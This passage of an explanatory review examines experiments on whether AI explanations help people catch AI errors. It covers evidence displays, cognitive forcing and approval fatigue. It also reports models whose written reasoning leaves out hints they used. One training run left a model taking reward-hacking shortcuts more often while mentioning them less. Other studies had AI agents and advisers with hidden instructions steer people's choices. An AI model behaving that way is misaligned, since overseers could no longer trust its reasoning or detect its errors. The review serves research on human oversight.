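| Logic, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

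On the logic questions, participants who saw AI-written explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. Calibrated reliance requires both, and few experiments on explanations have found both. These participants were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

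On the visual puzzles, students with written explanations had the lowest recovery rate of any group, at 16.2 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for students shown probabilities. Each rate comes from only 80 decisions, and the test across all four groups with AI narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also worked on different puzzles with different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the explanations, while a smaller network trained on this type of puzzle supplied the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles for each system to keep the number of errors equal, and some of these puzzles may have been harder to solve than others.

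Recovery is also a stricter measure than avoiding over-reliance, because a student who correctly suspects that the AI is wrong but picks another wrong panel doesn't count as having recovered. On puzzles that students could rarely solve alone, a low recovery rate may partly mean that they didn't know the answer.

The logic experiment is a cleaner comparison because ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI's answers for every group. Its main weakness is that the paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for the differences in recovery and in overall accuracy. This is probably a copying error, and the figure fits the accuracy results better. Recovery rates on the visual puzzles were spread about as widely as those in the logic experiment, with groups of the same size, but the statistic was only 7.59. The gain in accuracy therefore seems well supported, while the gain in recovery may not be statistically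 significant.

Several differences between the two tasks could explain why written explanations worked on only one of them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. A student can compare a written argument with the passage it refers to, but has to turn a written description of shapes into a picture before checking it against the grid. Participants in the maze study had the same trouble with written directions.

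The explanations also differed in content. The researchers asked the AI to explain its best choice for the puzzles, but for the logic questions they asked it to explain how each of the four options related to the argument, and showed students the unedited output. Students could therefore compare the case for the AI's answer with the case for the other options, much as Fok and Weld proposed for the maze with three exits. This may be why these explanations helped, although Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on questions from the same test. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect, because the task, the AI and the content of the explanations all changed together.

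The probabilities were also more informative on the puzzles, where the network often spread them over several options. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the puzzle answers students had already given: use the AI's answer if its top probability is more than 10 percentage points above the next, and otherwise use the student's. This would have produced 69.5 per cent accuracy, more than any group achieved, but no group used the rule while solving the puzzles.

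### Passages and evidence

If people need to verify an answer, a designer could show them the evidence instead of an explanation, as Kim and colleagues' results on sources suggested. Two experiments from 2026 compared evidence with written explanations in more detail.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 online workers to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The workers judged five answers per article, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The researchers had used an AI to help them write plausible errors, such as replacing camera traps with drones.

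One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The last group saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had instructed to justify the answer. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of this material, so the results don't measure whether people check, only how well they do it.

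In the table below, the rates for right and wrong answers follow from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance.

| Measure | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| All judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

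People given explanations caught about half as many errors as people given paragraphs. Overall accuracy still didn't differ reliably between the groups, because most of the answers were right and people with explanations accepted almost every right one. They also rated the AI that produced the answers as more trustworthy, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people given the whole article and 4.3 among people given paragraphs.

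The signal detection measures suggest that explanations made people less willing to object but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Using these averages, d′, which measures that ability, is about 2.0 with the whole article, 1.9 with paragraphs and 1.8 with explanations. The criterion, c, is 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively, so people with explanations needed far stronger evidence before they would object. Paragraphs made people somewhat readier to object than people with the whole article, so they rejected more right answers than the other groups.

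The instructions to participants may have contributed to this. They said that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants could reasonably take this for an independent review, but the model's task was to defend the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have produced a better result.

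A few paragraphs can also be too little to check a list or a summary. For example, someone who sees three paragraphs can't easily tell whether a list of threats to a species leaves one out. People who could read the whole article judged these answers most accurately, although their advantage was statistically significant only over explanations, not over paragraphs.

People who got explanations in this experiment couldn't see the article, so they had little to check the explanations against. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all participants access to evidence. They asked 208 online workers to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a wind turbine never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They could click to open two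 evidence documents on the same screen.

A third of the participants saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The rest saw only the verdict and a certainty figure.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
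| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations had no reliable effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they reduced the share of people who opened every document. Only three of the 208 participants opened none. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

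The experiment may understate how much explanations can mislead people in practice. Warren and colleagues changed the task after early participants concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, but even in the final version, participants could open a document with one click and had little else to do for up to five minutes. An overseer at work might have to find the document in another system while more cases wait.

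The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants also judged the evidence by its appearance, treating the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Showing evidence therefore shifts part of the overseer's problem to judging whether the evidence is sound and complete.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

An explanation may be easy to check and still be unfaithful. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the person verify the answer. For example, a path through a maze would be just as convincing if the AI had guessed the exit and worked out the path afterwards.

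This is true of an explanation that proves the answer, but most explanations only offer a reason for it. Suppose the bank's system actually refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the screen gives "no regular income" as the reason. If the officer finds that the applicant does have a regular income, she has disproved a reason that played no part in the refusal. If another applicant really has no regular income, the officer will confirm the stated reason and never learn about the postcode. She can rely on the stated reason to find the system's mistakes only if it is faithful to how the system decided.

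An extreme case is an explanation with no content. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. For a small job, 60 per cent of people agreed when the person gave no reason, 94 per cent when she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent when she said only that she had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

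| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Empty explanations seemed to work almost as well as real ones, though with groups this small, the difference in how many people chose the salad could be chance. The empty explanations also had some content. One told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is worthless, but the claim that the meal is best gave people something to act on, and those who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Because the salad wasn't a wrong answer, the experiment measures persuasion rather than over-reliance.

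Other experiments suggest that people don't accept just any explanation. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification study in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. People mostly went with their own intuition, and those who saw the explanations were less likely to follow the AI. People have their own opinions about songs, whereas few of Eiband's participants would have had a view on how the app should calculate calories.

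### Displayed reasoning

A language model's displayed reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, even though it looks like a direct record of how the model reached that answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, the resulting paper, reports that they did not always do so.

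Planted hints are artificial, and a model might disclose ordinary influences more often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without such hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different arguments each time. If it answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

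*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews related experiments that cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't produce it. The results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning on another. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from how easily someone can monitor a model. Even if every step a model writes down is genuine, a reader will be misled if the decisive factor is missing.

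Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

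According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

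The figures come from a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so they aren't estimates of how Gemini 4 Argon behaves. But Google's comparison with a similar run supports its account of the cause. In that run, the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

An overseer who read the model's reasoning in the affected run to look for shortcuts would have found fewer and fewer signs of them, even as the model took more. The solutions still contained the evidence, so someone who checked them directly could have found shortcuts that the reasoning left out. But checking them would have taken the effort that reading the reasoning was supposed to save.

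## Do explanations keep people checking, or give them a reason to stop?

People spend little time on many explanations, and the least when the AI agrees with what they already think. Most experiments record only the final decision, so it is harder to tell whether explanations also make people check other evidence less. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also recorded whether people opened the evidence, and explanations reduced the share who opened all of it.

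### How closely people read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare ways of presenting explanations. They assumed that participants would read every explanation, and had not planned to study how people read them. Their analysis covers 283 online participants, who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it.

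In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to pick the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where every participant's first answer was right and the AI agreed. The result shows that most of these participants didn't read that explanation closely, but it doesn't show that they were careless about the task.

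People spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they took about half as long to give their final answer as when it disagreed.

Reading explanations selectively saves time, but people may miss mistakes they share with the AI. Participants working alone were right 65.5 per cent of the time and the AI about 73 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 9 cases in 100, and on more if the same cases are hard for both. People have the least reason to read the explanation in these cases. If a loan officer and the system both mistake irregular deposits for unemployment, its recommendation will match hers, and she may never look at its reasons.

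The explanations came in three formats, all with the same information. The table compares each with a suggestion that had no explanation.

| Format | Time spent on the final answer | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights in the data | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times (could be chance) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times |

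People spent longest on the formats that most often changed their minds. Some of that time was spent just reading the text. The estimates for switching are also very imprecise, and the true figure for text could be anywhere from about 2 to 22.

More reading didn't reliably mean better judgement. Participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. Experienced participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, switching 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. However, the groups were small and the researchers did not test these differences. A designer who measured engagement by reading time would have rated the text explanations best, even for the inexperienced participants, whom they misled most.

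Another way to test whether people think about an explanation is to see whether they learn from it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) did this in three experiments on nutrition choices. People made better choices when they saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation, but they learned nothing they could use later without the AI. This was true even when they made their own choice first. They did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. People seem to have skipped the thinking because they had a recommendation, although what they remember is only indirect evidence of what they checked.

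### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original experiments, published in 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations.

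In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training. They showed participants how various factors had contributed to an AI's individual predictions and left them to infer how the system worked overall. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants' sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it.

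An overseer with this illusion could stop checking without realising it. After reading "no regular income" on twenty refusals, a loan officer may feel that she knows how the system decides and would recognise a bad refusal on sight. She would then open fewer files. The experiments make this plausible but don't demonstrate it, because they measured how well people thought they understood a system, not how often they checked it. Spillner and colleagues mention that the illusion also casts doubt on questionnaires that ask people whether an explanation helped.

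Explanations can instead make people less sure of themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals decided, case by case, whether to make a prediction or delegate it to an AI. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of flats. In the second, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay peer-to-peer loans. Participants saw the AI's predictions only at the end.

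Before starting, a randomly chosen group saw charts of how each input generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. Researchers call this a global explanation, while a local one, such as "no regular income", concerns a single case. This group's confidence matched their actual ability more closely. They delegated more often and made better choices about when to delegate.

The effect appeared mainly when the charts showed that the AI's logic differed from the participant's. Seeing the difference reduced participants' overconfidence but didn't change how they approached the task or how well they understood the AI.

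This result is mixed for oversight. Someone who delegates a prediction without seeing it has stopped checking, but may have a good reason to. For example, if a person is worse than the AI at judging new clients, her review of those cases may add more errors than it removes. In the earlier cost-benefit model, she has learned that her *h*, the chance that her check would reveal an error, is low.

The same reaction could also do harm. *Knowing (Not) to Know* warns that explanations may encourage over-reliance if they lower people's confidence in sound judgements. Suppose the bank's officer learns that the system puts great weight on regular deposits, while she has always put more on tax returns. She may conclude that she has been wrong about self-employed applicants. For this applicant her reasoning is better than the system's, but the explanation only shows her that the two differ.

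### Plans, steps and subproblems

A language model can display its reasoning in different formats, such as listing its steps in order or stating a plan before carrying it out. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes.

Lim and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 answer arithmetic problems, factual questions that required combining several facts, and logic puzzles in six formats. They kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in every format, so that differences in accuracy between formats wouldn't affect the comparison. They inserted one error, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Each participant checked solutions to one problem in all six formats, shown in random order, some with an error and some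 without.

| How the reasoning appeared | Preferred overall | Correct solutions flagged as wrong | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps chosen by a vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

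The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but people located only 57.1 per cent of the errors in that format. With plain steps, they located almost all the errors and raised the fewest false alarms. Lim and colleagues suggest that added structure can obscure an error or draw attention to the wrong place. Readers also have to compare the plan with the solution, whereas they can follow plain steps in order.

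The difference between the false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent could easily be due to chance. Each format received at most 50 judgements, and only some of those were of correct solutions, so the rates would fit two false alarms out of 26 and five out of 24. The gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is much larger, and the comparison is fair because both formats had errors only in arithmetic and logic problems. The subproblem and template formats also had errors in factual questions, so their scores depend partly on which errors people faced.

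Participants judged the formats more accurately than their overall preferences suggest. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain steps got the most votes. For locating errors, the most common choices were subproblems and plain steps, the two formats that worked best. People seem to have preferred plans for other reasons. For example, plans got the most votes for reliability and for confidence in a decision. An organisation that asks its overseers which display they like could therefore choose one that makes errors harder to find.

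People also disagreed about which steps mattered. Agreement on the key step ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who hope to save time by reading only the important parts of a long explanation may therefore choose different parts.

These solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the researchers had asked all participants to look for mistakes. The experiment therefore measures something close to the catch rate. It can't show how many people would read the steps if nobody asked them to, or if a solution had four hundred steps.

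### Fifty analysts and an agent with an opinion

An AI agent can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as produce text. Agents can work for long periods without human input and make many choices along the way. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

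*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, which employs two of the three researchers. They had to estimate whether an advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

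The analysis involved four decisions on which competent people could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time ("difference-in-differences") |
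| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also required it to stay honest, leave the data intact and switch to the other option if the data clearly favoured it.

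On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the four coin flips for those decisions were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

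KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a position switched in 60 per cent of cases where the agent disagreed with them, and estimates that disagreement made a switch 53 percentage points more likely. On 77 per cent of decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

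Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and 52 per cent credited the recommendation to themselves more than to the agent. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded by the agent or just went along with it. An analyst who weighed the case for difference-in-differences and found it convincing would choose that method and repeat the agent's argument for it. An analyst who accepted the suggestion without thinking would do the same when filling in the "justification" box, because the agent had given both of them the same argument.

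Analysts in the trial typed no reply on 39 per cent of decisions, which looks like disengagement, but they could have read and considered the argument without replying. Those who switched sides had clearly thought about the question at some point, but they may have switched because they were persuaded or because arguing would have taken longer.

In this trial the agent always argued for its side as well as it honestly could, so the results don't show how much its reasons influenced analysts beyond its preference alone. A further experiment could vary the quality of the arguments. If analysts follow good arguments much more often than poor ones, they are weighing the arguments. If they follow both equally, or follow a preference given without reasons, persuasion can't be the main cause of their agreement.

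The silence about the agent is also hard to interpret. Someone who has to justify a statistical method normally gives the statistical reasons, whoever first mentioned them. But experts can be poor judges of what influenced them. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties with manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

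Both options in this trial were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent weren't accepting a wrong output, and the measures of over-reliance from earlier experiments don't apply. Automation bias would mean that the analysts gave the agent more weight than the evidence warranted, and the 86 per cent figure doesn't show that they did. When the evidence doesn't favour either option, taking a capable assistant's suggestion is a reasonable way to choose.

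The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 6 per cent of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 per cent without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who noticed that the agent's code was sound might sensibly trust its other suggestions too, even though sound code doesn't show that the agent is right about which farms to count.

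A cooperative that hires an expert takes her signature on an analysis to mean that she has used her judgement on questions the data can't settle, but those choices may be arbitrary. In normal use they could also be uniform. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs, according to KIberblick. Ten analysts could therefore agree because they had all consulted the same agent, and a reader might mistake this for ten independent opinions. A reviewer looking for errors wouldn't notice, because no single choice is wrong.

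The trial is a limited guide to ordinary work. The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had begun.

People also follow an AI that argues for a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. They rated four options, one of which was designed to be the best, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option raised the odds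 that people preferred one by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 86.8 and 78.9 per cent of people still called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral one. The participants weren't experts at work, but deferring to the misleading advisers was an error that most of them didn't notice.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they act. If the requests come often and are nearly always harmless, people may start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose that one request in 200 is harmful, that reading a request takes 20 seconds, and that a careful reader recognises four out of five harmful ones. Under the cost-benefit model, reading is then worthwhile only if a harmful action would set the user back by more than 20 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) seconds, or about 83 minutes, so it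 isn't worthwhile for an edit that the user can undo in a moment.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

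Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, so they haven't necessarily given up oversight.

This account is reasonable, and it gives a good reason not to treat every unread approval as a failure. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that people are watching closely. People who approve each action in advance have less need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if attention stayed the same. Users also interrupt for different reasons. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow,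 stuck or doing too much. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have been unusually willing to trust an agent from the start.

Supervision becomes harder as the work becomes more complex. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent of those on highly complex tasks. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the median stretch lasted only about 45 seconds. A person who returns after 45 minutes has a long record to read, and it is hard to predict from the experiments on explanations how much of it they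 will read.

These figures come from the company that sells the agent, and another Claude model did much of the classification. The figures show what users clicked but not what they read before clicking, and even a precise count of approved requests would have the same limitation.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents waiting for human input cause 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions, and that Anthropic regards human attention as the bottleneck. When someone runs several agents, checking one request also delays the others, which sit idle while she reads it. A written reason could shorten each check, or it could make people feel safe approving requests at a glance.

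Users may intend to check more than they do. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) reports interviews with 17 scientists, several of whom described comparing AI-generated answers with the original publications. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. A fluent account of the agent's work wouldn't reveal the omitted sources, because it wouldn't mention them. Interviews record what people want to check and remember checking, rather than what they actually check. The analysts in the coin-flip trial could ask about alternatives but often didn't.

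Very few studies measure checking directly, and fewer still follow it for more than one session. The studies of reading times, inserted errors and analysts' conversations with the agent all used people who knew they were taking part in research, usually for an hour or less. Anthropic's records cover months of real work but include no comparison between requests with and without explanations. To detect any boredom that takes weeks to develop, researchers would have to keep planting errors and logging checks for weeks, among overseers with and without explanations.

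## Which designs reduce one failure without worsening the other?

Several designs make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI, but most of them also seem to make people reject more right ones. Almost no experiment has measured whether people keep checking the answers over time. A bank choosing between designs would need all three results. A screen that made loan officers distrust every recommendation would end over-reliance, but the bank would lose the benefit of the system. Even if a screen helped officers catch errors in the first week, it might no longer help them by the tenth.

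### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

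A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals and overlooked it in the rest. The researchers tried three kinds of forcing:

- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the worker clicked a button.
- **Update:** the worker decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the decision.
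- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

For comparison, some workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
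| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On a stricter measure that also required people to choose the best replacement, over-reliance was 30 per cent with immediate explanations and 26 per cent with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

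Buçinca and colleagues didn't report how often people rejected correct suggestions, but the table allows a rough estimate. The AI was right on about three-quarters of the meals. People who saw explanations immediately were right on 56 per cent of all meals and 8 per cent of those the AI got wrong, so they must have been right on about 72 per cent of those it got right. The same calculation gives 67 per cent for people with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI erred more than about one time in five. The averages are imprecise, though, and the true loss when the AI was right could be zero.

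People rated the forcing screens as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The evidence that they disliked the most effective designs is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this because forcing demands extra effort. But people didn't rate the task as harder with forcing, so effort may not be the whole reason. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ reliably, so the results also don't show which works best.

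The dislike was strongest among people who enjoy thinking hard, or have a high "need for cognition". Forcing reduced their over-reliance from 77 to 57 per cent, but they trusted and liked it less than immediate explanations. Among people with a lower need for cognition, over-reliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance, and ratings didn't change significantly. A bank that adopted forcing might therefore get most of its complaints from the officers it helped most.

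Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with explanations of why the AI's answer was better than another one. People accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with ordinary explanations, even when they had made their own choice first. In those cases, the explanation gave reasons against their choice, which may have cancelled the benefit of deciding alone.

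In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then wrote a response. Those who had to write their own version before seeing the AI's response used less of its text, but this didn't offset the harm when the AI had made things up. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

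A gentler version shows only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* describes a result in which partial solutions worked better than no explanation, and complete solutions worked better still. We would expect this from the maze experiments, because if an explanation lets people verify an answer, hiding part of it removes some of what they need to check.

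Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may work by making the task harder, which changes how much effort the task takes compared with using the explanation. If so, its effect may depend as much on the task as on the forcing rule.

Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation comes closest to a remedy for disengagement, because they have nothing to approve yet. But the loan officer with sixty files could appear to think by entering a quick guess and then accepting the recommendation, as some of Holstein's participants did. A 30-second wait per file would add half an hour to his work, and he could spend that time looking at his phone. Buçinca's participants worked for about 15 minutes, so we can't tell from their results whether these designs keep people thinking after the novelty wears off.

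### Reminders, uncertainty and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three changes to the advice itself. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

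One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The researchers left out the final answer for the last group, so people had to work out what the argument or calculation implied.

The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

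| Advice | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% |

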